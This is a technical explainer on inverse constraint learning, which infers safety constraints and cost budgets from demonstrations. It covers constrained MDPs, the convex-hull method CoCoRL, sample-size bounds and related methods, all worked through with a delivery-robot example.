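# Representations of safe sets and cost functions learned from demonstrations

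## What demonstrations reveal about constraints nobody wrote down

Inverse constraint learning infers, from examples of acceptable behaviour, the limits that behaviour respected. A programmer who wants a machine to drive a car or carry parcels can usually write down the goal, but the limits are harder to specify. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a motorway, where the proper distance to the next car shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows in bad weather. Few drivers could state this rule, though most follow it, so recordings of their driving contain some information about it. How much a learner can extract depends on its prior knowledge and on the mathematical form it gives the constraint.

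As a hypothetical example of these definitions, a delivery robot crosses a town in short, equal time steps. Each step has two features: x is 1 if the robot is in the pedestrian zone and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if it is moving at high speed and 0 otherwise. The town limits the total of the two, but the learner does not know the limit.

### Rewards, costs and budgets

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function r(s,a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

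A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget. A cost function c(s,a) scores how much a state and action count against a constraint, and the budget is the most that may accumulate. In the version that Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, the expected cost of a policy is

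J(π) = the expected value of c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + …

and a policy is feasible if this quantity stays within the budget for every cost function. The robot has a single cost, c = x + y, and a budget of 5. A fast step inside the zone costs 2, and a slow step on an ordinary road costs nothing.

One can also add up the cost by situation instead of by time. Let μ(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. This is the policy's occupancy measure, and when states and actions are finite in number,

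J(π) = Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a),

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a policy of the robot has an occupancy of 0.5 for slow steps in the zone, 0.5 for fast steps in the zone, 3.5 for fast steps on the road and 5.5 for slow steps on the road. (The four numbers have to add up to 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.) The expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 3.5 × 1 + 5.5 × 0 = 5, exactly the budget. As Liu and colleagues point out, the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy itself, and this linearity is what makes a geometric treatment possible.

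An occupancy measure has one number for every state and action, which is far too many for most real machines. Feature expectations compress it into one short vector per policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) defines them as the expected discounted totals of a few chosen features along a policy's trajectories. Suppose x is 1 when the robot is in the zone, y is 1 when it moves fast, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the robot moves slowly in the zone, then fast in the zone, then fast on the road, and slowly on the road from then on, its x total is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and its y total is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. Averaging such totals over many runs gives an estimate of the policy's feature expectations. If a second run gave (0, 1.9), the estimate from the two would be (0.95, 1.805). In practice, Abbeel and Ng cut each trajectory off after a finite number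 of steps, which introduces a small error that they can bound.

When the cost is a weighted sum of the features, the feature expectations are enough to compute the expected cost. The policy whose occupancies appear above has feature expectations (1, 4), so its expected cost is again 1 + 4 = 5.

### Hard constraints, budgets and two kinds of safe set

A budget limits the expected total cost, whereas a hard constraint applies at every step. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) define a hard constraint as requiring the constraint function to stay at or below zero with probability 1 at each time step. The usual reason for using one is to prevent collisions. A self-driving car has to avoid them altogether, as Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) argue in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, and a penalty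 per collision does not express that requirement. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero is equivalent to a hard constraint, because the expected total can be zero only if every step has zero cost with probability 1.

With any budget above zero, a robot can keep its expected cost within the budget and still exceed it on some days. Suppose the cost is the sum of two features, the budget is 5, and the robot picks one of two policies at random each morning. With probability 0.9 it follows a policy with feature totals of (2, 2), and with probability 0.1 it follows one with totals of (5, 5). Its feature expectations are 0.9 × (2, 2) + 0.1 × (5, 5) = (2.3, 2.3), so its expected cost is 4.6, which is within the budget. But on days when it follows the second policy, the cost is 10, twice the budget.

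The coin is a reasonable device to use. Abbeel and Ng also make one random choice at the start of a trajectory, which lets them build a policy whose feature expectations match any weighted average of those of other policies. Lindner and colleagues note that in some CMDPs every optimal policy randomises. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves a limit on how much randomising an optimal policy needs. If M constraints can all be met, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises.

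The difference between steps and totals carries over to the phrase "safe set", which has two meanings. A safe set of states contains the states, or pairs of state and action, that an agent may enter at any single step. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the complement, a set of forbidden pairs. Their general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road may not exceed 100 km/h because of the law, and cannot accelerate faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. One reading of the speedometer settles whether the car is breaking the speed limit. (Whether a permitted state still leaves a way to avoid the forbidden ones is another matter, and depends on the dynamics.)

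A safe set of policies contains the policies that satisfy all the constraints, and is usually drawn as a region in the space of feature expectations. For the robot, this region consists of the feature expectations it can achieve on or below the line x + y = 5. A single step can't be placed inside or outside the region, because the same fast step through the zone can belong to some policies that keep within the budget and to others that exceed it. A list of forbidden states therefore cannot express a trade-off between zone time and speed, and a positive budget guarantees nothing about any particular delivery.

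### Why the demonstrations leave the constraint open

People tried to infer goals from behaviour before they tried to infer constraints. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a decision process without a reward, plus a policy or samples of its behaviour, and looks for a reward function under which that policy is optimal. Scobee and Sastry trace the idea to Kalman's work on control theory in 1964. Ng and Russell applied it to Markov decision processes in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy, including a reward of zero everywhere, which fits any policy.

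The ambiguity may do no harm if the goal is only to imitate the expert. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for a policy whose feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, that policy's expected reward is within ε of the expert's, even if the algorithm hasn't found the true weights.

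Ambiguity matters more for constraints than for rewards. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) follows the usual division of the two problems: inverse reinforcement learning recovers the reward of an unconstrained expert, while inverse constraint learning recovers the constraint of an expert who maximises a known reward. The purpose of learning a constraint is to apply it to tasks that nobody demonstrated. A robot sent to a new address needs a new route, and two constraints that both allow the demonstrated route may not both allow the new one.

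Demonstrations give only positive examples of acceptable behaviour, so a learner can fit them without error either by forbidding everything the demonstrators left out or by forbidding nothing. If the robot's human operators never steer it across the market square, the recordings look the same whether the council has closed the square to robots, the square is open but slower than the street beside it, or no parcel was going that way.

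Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets consistent with demonstrations in a grid of 25 cells. An agent moves between neighbouring cells, including diagonally, and takes the shortest route from a start to a goal that avoids a hidden U-shaped region. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2²⁵ candidate unsafe sets, about 33.6 million. A safe demonstration shows that the cells it crosses are safe, but not whether the others are.

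| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates left, using the safe paths alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidates left, treating shorter untaken paths as unsafe | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The lower row uses one more inference. Since the demonstrator wanted the shortest permitted path, any shorter path between the same two cells must cross at least one unsafe cell. After four demonstrations, the safe paths alone leave eight cells undetermined, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. The extra inference reduces these to three. Two cells remain in doubt, and at least one of them is unsafe. Further demonstrations of the same kind would not determine which cells are unsafe, because no task in this world has a shorter path that passes through only one of the two.

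### Knowledge that breaks the tie

The count fell from 256 to 3 because Chou and colleagues knew, from outside the recordings, what the demonstrator wanted and that the demonstrator was good at getting it. Inverse constraint learning methods rely on some mixture of assumptions about the demonstrator's reward, the demonstrator's optimality and the form of the constraint.

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward, because if the constraint is a penalty added to an unknown reward, the learner can't tell whether a movement served to avoid the penalty or to do the task better. This assumption is sometimes easy to meet. Scobee and Sastry suggest using a generic goal, such as reaching the destination in the least time, or a reward learned earlier under familiar conditions. In one of their experiments, they learned a reward from people walking through an empty space, then looked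 for the obstacle that would explain how people walked later.

Assuming a known reward is harder to defend for drivers, who differ in their routes and tastes. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes neither a fully known reward nor a single type of expert. Its method groups the trajectories and learns reward weights for each group, along with the constraints that all groups share. Lindner and colleagues do not use the reward at all and rely instead on the form of the constraint.

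Knowing the reward helps little if the demonstrator was careless. If a possible path had a higher reward than the one taken, a competent demonstrator must have had a reason to avoid it, but this inference fails if the demonstrator overlooked the path. Chou and colleagues allow for demonstrators who fall short of the optimum by at most a fraction δ. If the task is to minimise travel time, they count a route as certainly unsafe only if it takes less than the demonstrated time divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.1, a 22-minute delivery shows that routes under 20 minutes are unsafe but leaves a 21-minute route in doubt. Scobee and Sastry model the demonstrator as noisily optimal, with the probability of a path growing exponentially in its reward, so small lapses are expected and large ones are rare.

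Inferring a constraint from the short cuts a demonstrator avoids also requires knowledge of the dynamics. A learner that does not know how sharply the robot can turn cannot tell whether a short cut is forbidden or impossible. Some methods take the equations of motion as given, and others let the learner experiment in the environment, where it may break the constraint it is trying to find. Zhang and colleagues avoid such experiments by fitting a model of the dynamics to the safe demonstrations, but they then have to deal with errors in the model.

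Even when the reward, the dynamics and the demonstrator's optimality are given, the learner in the 25-cell world cannot tell three sets apart. It can choose among them only by assuming something about the constraint itself. It could assume that the unsafe region is a single piece, that the region is a box, or, as Lindner and colleagues do, that each cost is linear in known features. The linearity assumption is weaker than it sounds, because with finitely many states and actions the occupancy measure can itself serve as the features.

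Another common choice is to prefer the smallest constraint that accounts for the behaviour, which rules out the trivial answer of forbidding everything undemonstrated. But according to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), finding the minimal set among all combinations of candidate constraints is intractable, so greedy search is needed instead.

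Prior assumptions about the unsafe region are easy to make but hard to check, because demonstrations that satisfy the true constraint also satisfy many wrong ones. Chou and colleagues found that such assumptions improved recovery of the unsafe region in their experiments. They also warn that their method no longer guarantees a conservative estimate when it uses these assumptions.

The delivery robot example shows the same choices in two dimensions. The true constraint is x + y ≤ 5, but the learner has only the feature expectations of three policies that human operators demonstrated. An operator with urgent parcels for addresses outside the zone produced (1, 4), one whose customers live inside the zone produced (4, 1), and one with little to deliver produced (1, 1). All three points satisfy the true constraint, but they also satisfy the separate limits x ≤ 4 and y ≤ 4. Under those limits,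 the learner would accept a policy at (4, 4), whose true cost, x + y, is 8.

Suppose the learner also knows that there is a single linear budget, and that the operators behind (1, 4) and (4, 1) would have exceeded it if they could. Then both averages lie on the boundary, and the only line through them is x + y = 5. The learner must exclude the average (1, 1) from this calculation because its operator needed only 2 of the 5 units. If the learner attributed this low use to a constraint, it would add limits that do not exist, such as a minimum amount of time in the pedestrian zone. If the operators' aims are unknown, the learner can still rely on weighted averages of the three points, as the convex hull method does.

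## The convex hull of demonstrated feature expectations

Any weighted average of safe policies is safe. If a robot chooses among them at random each morning, its expected cost is no higher than that of the costliest one, which is within the budget. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Lindner and colleagues based their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), on the safety of such averages. It infers shared constraints from demonstrators who pursue different, unknown rewards, without a model of the dynamics.

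### From demonstrations to inferred costs

CoCoRL starts from k demonstrators whose policies are all safe. The learner estimates each policy's feature expectations from the recorded trajectories, which gives one point per demonstrator in a space with one dimension per feature. For the robot, the three operators' points are (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 1), where the first coordinate is zone time and the second is speed.

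The convex hull of these points, here a triangle, is the learner's estimate of the safe set of policies. CoCoRL needs the hull's sides rather than its corners, because each side gives a linear inequality that a CMDP accepts as a constraint. The flat sides of a hull in any number of dimensions are called facets. Each facet gives an inequality a·f ≤ b, where f is a policy's vector of feature expectations, a is a list of weights and b is a number. The learner uses a as the weights of a cost function and b as its budget. A policy then stays within all the inferred budgets exactly when its feature expectations lie in the hull.

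| Side of the triangle | Inferred cost of one step | Inferred budget | A real rule of the town? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y ≤ 5 | x + y | 5 | yes |
| x ≥ 1 | −x | −1 | no |
| y ≥ 1 | −y | −1 | no |

The two spurious rows appear because no operator stayed out of the zone and none drove slowly all day. A cost of −x with a budget of −1 requires the robot to spend at least one discounted step in the pedestrian zone, even on days when it has no parcel to deliver there. The inferred constraints also forbid a policy at (0.5, 0.5), although its true cost of 1 is lower than any operator's.

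The learner then passes the inferred costs and budgets, along with the reward of a new task, to a CMDP solver. When there are few states and actions, the problem can be solved as a linear programme over occupancy measures. The solver finds the non-negative values μ(s,a) that maximise total reward, subject to the inferred budgets and one balance equation per state. This equation requires the visits to a state to equal its probability as a starting state plus γ times the expected transitions into it. At this stage the learner does need the dynamics, or a simulator to train in.

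Suppose that a new task gives a reward of 2 for each step in the zone and 1 for each fast step, so that a policy's expected reward is 2x + y. A linear reward always has a maximum at a corner of a polytope, and the rewards at the three corners are 6, 9 and 3, so the learner chooses (4, 1). If the robot can reach every non-negative pair on or below the line x + y = 5, the best safe policy is (5, 0), with a reward of 10, so restricting the learner to the hull reduces the robot's reward by a tenth.

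### Why the hull is safe, and why nothing larger is

The safety proof takes one line. Let the true constraints be φⱼ·f ≤ ξⱼ, where φⱼ holds the weights of the j-th cost and ξⱼ is its budget. The learner knows neither, nor how many constraints there are. Every demonstrated point pᵢ satisfies all of them. Now take any policy π whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrated points, f(π) = Σ λᵢ pᵢ. Its expected cost is

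φⱼ·f(π) = Σ λᵢ (φⱼ·pᵢ) ≤ Σ λᵢ ξⱼ = ξⱼ,

because the weights λᵢ add up to 1. The same argument covers every constraint at once.

The proof does not require the demonstrators to be good at their tasks. A lazy operator helps as much as a keen one, and the point (1, 1) enlarges the triangle even though it gives no information about where the budget lies. This is an advantage over methods that infer a constraint from the shortcuts an expert did not take.

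Two other assumptions do matter. One is that every demonstrator was safe. If a reckless fourth operator is added at (5, 5), the hull then includes (4.5, 3), the point halfway between that operator and (4, 1), which has a cost of 7.5. A single unsafe demonstrator can therefore add unsafe points to the set. The hull's shape doesn't reveal this, because an extreme point could come from a demonstrator who was daring but safe or from one who broke the constraints.

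The other assumption is that the costs are linear in features the learner has. Suppose the town cared only about fast steps inside the zone, with a budget of zero. The operators at (1, 4) and (4, 1) might both slow down whenever they enter the zone. A learner that records only x and y would then accept any policy at (2.5, 2.5), including one whose 2.5 discounted fast steps all occur inside the zone, because x and y are the same whether or not the zone time and the fast time overlap. If a third feature counted fast steps inside the zone, it would be zero for every safe demonstrator and therefore for every point in their hull.

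Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set a learner can guarantee to be safe from this information. A plane can always separate a convex set from a point outside it. So if a policy has feature expectations q outside the hull, some plane has all the demonstrated points on one side and q on the other. That plane is a possible linear constraint under which every demonstrator was safe and q is not. The learner can't rule out this constraint by assuming the demonstrators would have behaved differently under it, because it doesn't know their rewards, and if the reward were zero everywhere, any safe policy would be optimal. For example, the point (4.5, 0.5) has a true cost of exactly 5 and is safe, but a town that limits zone time to 4 could have produced the same three recordings, and the point would be illegal there.

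So the triangle can grow only with more information. One example is knowing that costs never fall when a feature rises, which means that more zone time or more speed can't make a policy safer. Any point below and to the left of a safe point is then safe as well, and the certified set becomes x ≤ 4, y ≤ 4 and x + y ≤ 5, with x and y nonnegative. A policy no longer has to visit the zone, and the set now includes (0.5, 0.5), though the best reward on the task 2x + y is still 9. Someone could also supply an obviously safe policy, such as leaving the robot in its depot all day. This adds (0, 0) to the demonstrations, and the hull of (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4) also contains (0.5, 0.5).

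### How many demonstrations are enough

An estimate that is always safe could still be uselessly small. The shortfall between the best reward in the true safe set and the best reward in the hull is the regret, which was 10 − 9 = 1 in the example. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of demonstrations after which regret is unlikely. Their result assumes that demonstrators are exactly optimal for their own rewards, that those rewards are independent draws from some distribution, and that the reward of the new task comes from the same distribution. If the true safe set has at most V corners, the probability of any regret at all is at most δ once

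k > ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − δ/V).

With 10 corners and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is ln 0.01 / ln 0.99, or about 458, so roughly 460 demonstrations are enough.

The formula comes from bounding the chance of regret one corner at a time. An optimal demonstrator with a linear reward sits at a corner of the true safe set. (Ties are possible, but they have probability zero under a typical distribution of rewards.) The new task causes regret only if no demonstrator has visited its best corner. For a corner that is best with probability p, the chance that it is best for the new task and that all k demonstrators missed it is p(1 − p)ᵏ. If p is at most δ/V, this product is at most δ/V. If p is larger, (1 − p)ᵏ is below (1 − δ/V)ᵏ, which the condition on k makes smaller than δ/V. Summing over the V corners bounds the chance of regret by δ.

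This argument gives a loose bound because it bounds the two factors separately. The product p(1 − p)³⁷ never exceeds 0.0099 for any p, so ten corners contribute less than 0.1 in total, and 37 demonstrations are enough. If all ten corners are equally likely, 22 are enough. The figure of 460 therefore overstates how many demonstrations CoCoRL needs under the same assumptions.

A learner can have zero regret on tasks from one distribution without recovering the whole safe set. The robot's true safe set has corners at (0, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 5). If every customer pays for zone time and for speed, optimal operators only visit (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the hull of even a thousand demonstrations is just the line segment between those two points. The learner will serve further customers of this kind with zero regret, but it will always use the full budget of 5 every day, so it can't make a quiet delivery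 if someone later asks for one. The operators at (1, 4) and (4, 1) in the running example are not at corners of the true set, so the theorem doesn't cover them, although the safety proof does.

Few demonstrators are exactly optimal. A common model of imperfect ones is Boltzmann rationality, the noisy optimality that Scobee and Sastry assume for paths, applied here to the choice of a policy. A parameter β sets how strongly reward matters. At β = 0 the demonstrator is indifferent, and as β grows the choice concentrates on the best policies. For safe demonstrators of this type, Lindner and colleagues give the condition

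k > ln(δ/V) / ln(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ))),

where d is the number of features. Take β = 1, two features and γ = 0.9, and keep V = 10 and δ = 0.1. The exponential is e⁻²⁰, about two billionths, and the bound comes to about 2.2 billion demonstrations. At one a minute, these would take more than four thousand years to record.

The way this bound changes with β suggests that it may be invalid, not just very conservative. At β = 0 the exponential equals 1, the denominator goes to minus infinity, and a single demonstration appears to be enough, although a demonstrator who picks safe policies at random has no reason to land on a corner. At β = 2 the bound rises to about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The bound therefore gets larger as demonstrators improve, even though at most 460 demonstrations are needed when they are perfect.

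The trouble comes from a lemma in the appendix, which is supposed to bound from below the probability that a Boltzmann demonstrator hits a given corner. What the proof bounds is a probability density, and it then uses that density as if it were a probability. The difference matters here. Randomised policies form a continuum, and a continuous distribution gives every single point probability zero, however high the density is there. One could restrict the demonstrator to a finite list of policies, so that a corner on the list had some positive probability, but that probability would depend on the length of the list, which the formula does not contain. (The last line of the lemma also has d² where the theorem has d.)

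A Boltzmann demonstrator with a large β should still often come close to a good corner, so regret should probably shrink as demonstrations accumulate. A sound theorem would presumably bound the probability that regret exceeds some small positive amount, rather than the probability that it exceeds zero. CoCoRL's no-regret convergence is proven for exactly optimal demonstrators but not for noisy ones. This gap does not affect the safety of the hull, because that proof does not depend on how demonstrators choose.

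### When the averages are only estimates

So far the demonstrated points have been exact. A real learner estimates each point by averaging a finite number of trajectories, and sampling error can place a corner of the hull outside the true safe set. For example, if the learner estimates the operator's true point of (4, 1) as (4.2, 1.1), the hull includes a point with a cost of 5.3.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows how many trajectories guard against this. Suppose that the discounted cost of one trajectory always lies in a range of width W, that there are n constraints and k demonstrators, and that the learner wants every estimated cost to be within ε of the truth, in the dangerous direction, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then

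W² ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²)

trajectories per demonstrator are enough. One step of the robot costs between 0 and 2, so a discounted total lies between 0 and 20. With one constraint, three operators, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the answer is about 3,300 trajectories from each operator. Errors do not pile up inside the hull. A policy there has a cost that is a weighted average of the corner costs, so if no corner is more than 0.5 over the budget, no policy in the hull is either.

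Lindner and colleagues prove a bound of the same type with McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's. They appear to drop a square when applying it in the appendix, which makes the number of trajectories they require too small. The argument still works with the corrected, larger number.

A bound of this kind allows a small overshoot. To avoid any overshoot, CoCoRL has a stricter variant based on the guaranteed hull, which is the intersection of all the hulls that can be formed by choosing one point from the confidence region around each estimated point. If every true point lies in its region, the true hull is one of the hulls being intersected, so it contains the guaranteed hull.

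If each of the six coordinates in the robot example is uncertain by 0.2 in either direction, the guaranteed hull shrinks to the triangle x ≥ 1.2, y ≥ 1.2 and x + y ≤ 4.6. Its best corner for the reward 2x + y is (3.4, 1.2), where the reward is 8. On this task, uncertainty about the averages therefore lowers the reward by as much again as the gap between the hull and the true set. The construction also needs more demonstrators than features. With only two demonstrators, the uncertain points give a collection of slightly different line segments, and no point lies on all of them.

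### Facets in many dimensions

A computer can easily find a convex hull in two, three or four dimensions. Lindner and colleagues use Quickhull, a standard algorithm that begins with a simple shape, repeatedly adds a point outside it and replaces the facets visible from that point with new ones. The algorithm computes every facet, and each one becomes a separate constraint for the solver. The number of facets can grow rapidly with the dimension. A hull of 100 points has at most 100 sides in the plane and at most 4,850 facets in four dimensions, but in ten dimensions it can have about 61 million.

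One remedy is to use fewer points. CoCoRL can select vertices greedily, repeatedly adding the demonstration farthest outside the hull of those already chosen and stopping when the rest are inside or nearly inside it. Starting from (1, 4), the learner would add (4, 1), which is farthest away, and then (1, 1). Another operator at (1.5, 1.5) would add nothing because that point lies inside the triangle. Stopping early can reduce reward but doesn't compromise safety, because the hull of some of the points always lies inside the hull of all of them.

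A linear programme over occupancy measures can also avoid facets altogether by treating the weights λᵢ as additional unknowns and requiring the policy's feature expectations to equal Σ λᵢ pᵢ. A hundred demonstrations then add a hundred unknowns and one equation per feature, whatever the number of facets. However, this method does not produce a list of inferred costs that a person can inspect. Anyone who reads the table for the robot will notice the rule that requires time in the pedestrian zone and can ask whether it belongs there, but a list of weights on demonstrators would not reveal that rule.

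Even the list becomes hard to interpret when there are at least as many features as demonstrators. The hull of two points in the plane is a segment with no area, so the learner infers an equation instead of a limit. With only the operators at (1, 4) and (4, 1), it would require x + y to equal exactly 5. Similarly, fifty demonstrators in a space of fifty features would fix at least one weighted combination of the features to a single value, and the learner would treat any departure from that value as unsafe.

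### Gridworlds and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL in gridworlds and in a driving simulation. No earlier algorithm learned constraints from demonstrations with unknown rewards, so they built several baselines by adapting inverse reinforcement learning. One infers a separate reward for each demonstrator and adds their average to the new task's reward. Another splits each inferred reward into a part specific to that demonstrator and a penalty that all demonstrators share. A third, unlike CoCoRL, is given the true rewards and learns only the shared penalty.

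In the gridworlds, some cells hold rewards and others have a limit on how often the agent may visit them on average. The grids are small enough for a linear programme to find exact optimal policies, and the experiments used these both to generate the demonstrations and to score the results. The experiments covered three situations. In the simplest, the agent faced new rewards of the same kind in the same grid as the demonstrations. In the second, the goals moved to other cells while the limits stayed in place. In the hardest, the dynamics changed, so an agent trained on demonstrations from a grid where every move succeeds had to act in one where moves sometimes fail.

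Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL's policies satisfied the constraints in all three situations, and their return approached that of the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. The baselines built on inverse reinforcement learning violated the constraints, including the one that knew the true rewards, as expected from two propositions about reward penalties in the same work. CoCoRL's safety here mostly confirms a theorem, since the gridworlds satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions. The return is more informative, because the hull could have been safe but far too small to allow a high return.

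In a harder test, a simulated car has to cross an intersection with other traffic, and the features no longer fully describe its behavior. The hull uses four features that count unwanted events, including driving too fast and driving too close to other vehicles. Features that describe where the car is going appear only in the reward. Finding an exact solution is infeasible, so the solver samples many controllers, keeps the best of those that satisfy the inferred constraints, and samples again around them. This search, called the constrained cross-entropy method, is not guaranteed to find the best controller.

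The driving experiments repeated the three situations with 5 random seeds. In the transfer to a new task, the car had to leave the intersection by a different exit than in the demonstrations. In the transfer to a new environment, the demonstrators drove among defensive drivers and the learner among aggressive ones. CoCoRL again returned safe controllers. The baselines' controllers often earned high rewards but violated constraints that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. With only five seeds and synthetic drivers and traffic, the experiment provides little evidence of how CoCoRL would handle recordings of people, some of whom break the rules.

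The safety proof still holds when the dynamics change, because the inequality φⱼ·f ≤ ξⱼ depends on the feature totals and not on the environment that produced them. If five units of zone time plus speed were acceptable on dry roads and the town keeps the same rule on ice, then any policy whose feature totals on ice lie in the hull of the dry-road demonstrations is also safe. The learner has to measure those totals on ice.

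Such a policy may not exist. The inferred rule y ≥ 1 requires fast driving, so the triangle contains no policy for a robot whose motor is too weak for a single fast step. In the driving experiments, CoCoRL falls back to a default controller when the solver finds nothing inside the hull. This is sensible, but the hull does nothing to make that controller safe. Someone must have designed it to be safe by other means, and a low rate of violations in the transfer tests is partly due to the default controller.

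### Whether the learner only replays its experts

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, call CoCoRL elegant but object that it treats any unseen behaviour as unsafe and makes the learner play a mixture of the demonstrated trajectories. They argue that such a learner can't generalise in any useful way and might do very badly on a new task.

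The objection is provably right when the new task's reward is linear in the features that define the hull and the dynamics have not changed. A linear reward reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner, and the corners of the hull are demonstrations, so no policy in the hull achieves a higher reward than the best demonstrator. The robot's answer to the task 2x + y, for example, was (4, 1), which is one operator's average. A learner could have found the same answer without constructing the hull, by scoring each operator on the new reward and copying the best one.

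The gridworlds belong to this class because their features are occupancies. Two policies with the same occupancy measure act the same way in every state they visit, so a policy in the hull acts like a mixture of the demonstrators. The experiments of Lindner and colleagues are consistent with this. In the gridworlds, imitating the demonstrations did as well as CoCoRL, even with new goals, as long as the dynamics stayed the same. Regret vanishes in the convergence theorem because, after enough demonstrations, some demonstrator has probably already solved the new task.

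The objection fails when the hull's features constrain little of the behaviour. Suppose the robot receives a parcel for a street that none of the three operators visited. A route there with one slow stretch through the zone and some fast driving might have totals of (2, 2), the equally weighted average of the three operators' points. The route is then in the hull, even though no operator drove any part of it. Behaviour in the hull has to match a mixture of demonstrators only in zone time and speed.

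In the intersection example, the hull covers four event features but not the destination. A controller can therefore take an exit that no demonstrator took, provided that it speeds and crowds other cars no more than some mixture of the demonstrators did. Copying the demonstrators' actions would send the car to the wrong exit. Copying is also not guaranteed to be safe when the dynamics change. In a grid where moves can land in the wrong cell, an agent that repeats the demonstrated actions ends up in different cells, with different feature totals. CoCoRL instead searches for new actions that bring the totals back into the hull.

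The objection still holds for performance. On a task that rewards speed and penalizes time in the zone, with a reward of y − x, the best point in the triangle is (1, 4), with a reward of 3, while the best safe policy is (0, 5), with a reward of 5. If the task is to disturb the town as little as possible, with a reward of −x − y, the learner gets −2, while a parked robot gets 0. No bound applies to these losses when the new reward comes from a different distribution than the demonstrators' rewards. The designer can reduce them by using fewer features for the hull, since the hull doesn't restrict the learner along an omitted feature. But omitting a feature is safe only if no true cost depends on it, and the demonstrations can't confirm that.

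Kim and colleagues instead use a learner that knows the reward of every demonstrated task and searches a given class of constraint functions. It alternates between finding the best policy for each task under the current constraint and picking the constraint that penalizes these policies most relative to the experts. This penalizes high-reward behaviour that the experts avoided. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the experts, on average over tasks from the same distribution. The policy for a particular new task may still be unsafe, whereas the hull guarantees safety for each policy in it.

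Knowing the rewards does help the learned constraint generalise. In one of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze whose walls it can cross at a cost. A constraint network trained on only one task learned walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks, while one trained on all ten approximately recovered the maze. For the delivery robot, recovering x + y ≤ 5 from the two keen operators would let the learner reach (5, 0). Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements for exact recovery are demanding in general. When the cost can take any value for each state and action, their condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and the constraint must limit every one of those experts.

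More recent work on mixed demonstrators uses methods other than the hull but has the same difficulty with behaviour that nobody showed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* addresses the problem most similar to CoCoRL's. Its method marks a cell as forbidden if doing so makes the observed trajectories more probable across its groups of demonstrators. On a 36-cell grid, with ten trajectories from a demonstrator who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks, it found the forbidden water cells. It also forbade several dry cells that neither demonstrator had any reason to visit. These false prohibitions resemble the rule that the robot must spend time in the pedestrian zone, except that they apply to places instead of averages.

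*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* addresses this excess of caution and criticizes methods that reject a whole trajectory because of one undemonstrated step. Its learner observes the task reward, estimates how promising each action is, and tries to keep the estimates for unfamiliar states below those for similar demonstrated ones. It may therefore pass through an unfamiliar state if it expects to return to a familiar one. This gives it more freedom than a learner confined to the hull, but it no longer has an inner approximation of the safe set, and some of the unfamiliar states it crosses may be unsafe.

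## Linear costs and reward penalties

The convex hull limits the delivery robot to mixtures of what its operators did, so the robot stops at (4, 1) even though the town would allow (5, 0). A learner can go further if it assumes that the town has exactly one linear limit. It then looks for weights w and a budget b such that a policy is safe when w·f ≤ b, where f is the policy's vector of feature expectations. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are safe, so with d features the learner has d numbers to find.

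### Finding the weights and the budget

Every demonstrator who used up the whole budget supplies one equation, w·f = b. The operators at (1, 4) and (4, 1) give

w₁ + 4w₂ = b and 4w₁ + w₂ = b.

The solution is the line x + y = 5 from before, with equal weights. If both weights are 1, the budget is 5. The equations do not determine which side of the line is safe, but the operator at (1, 1) was safe at a cost of only 2, so the safe side is the one with costs below the budget.

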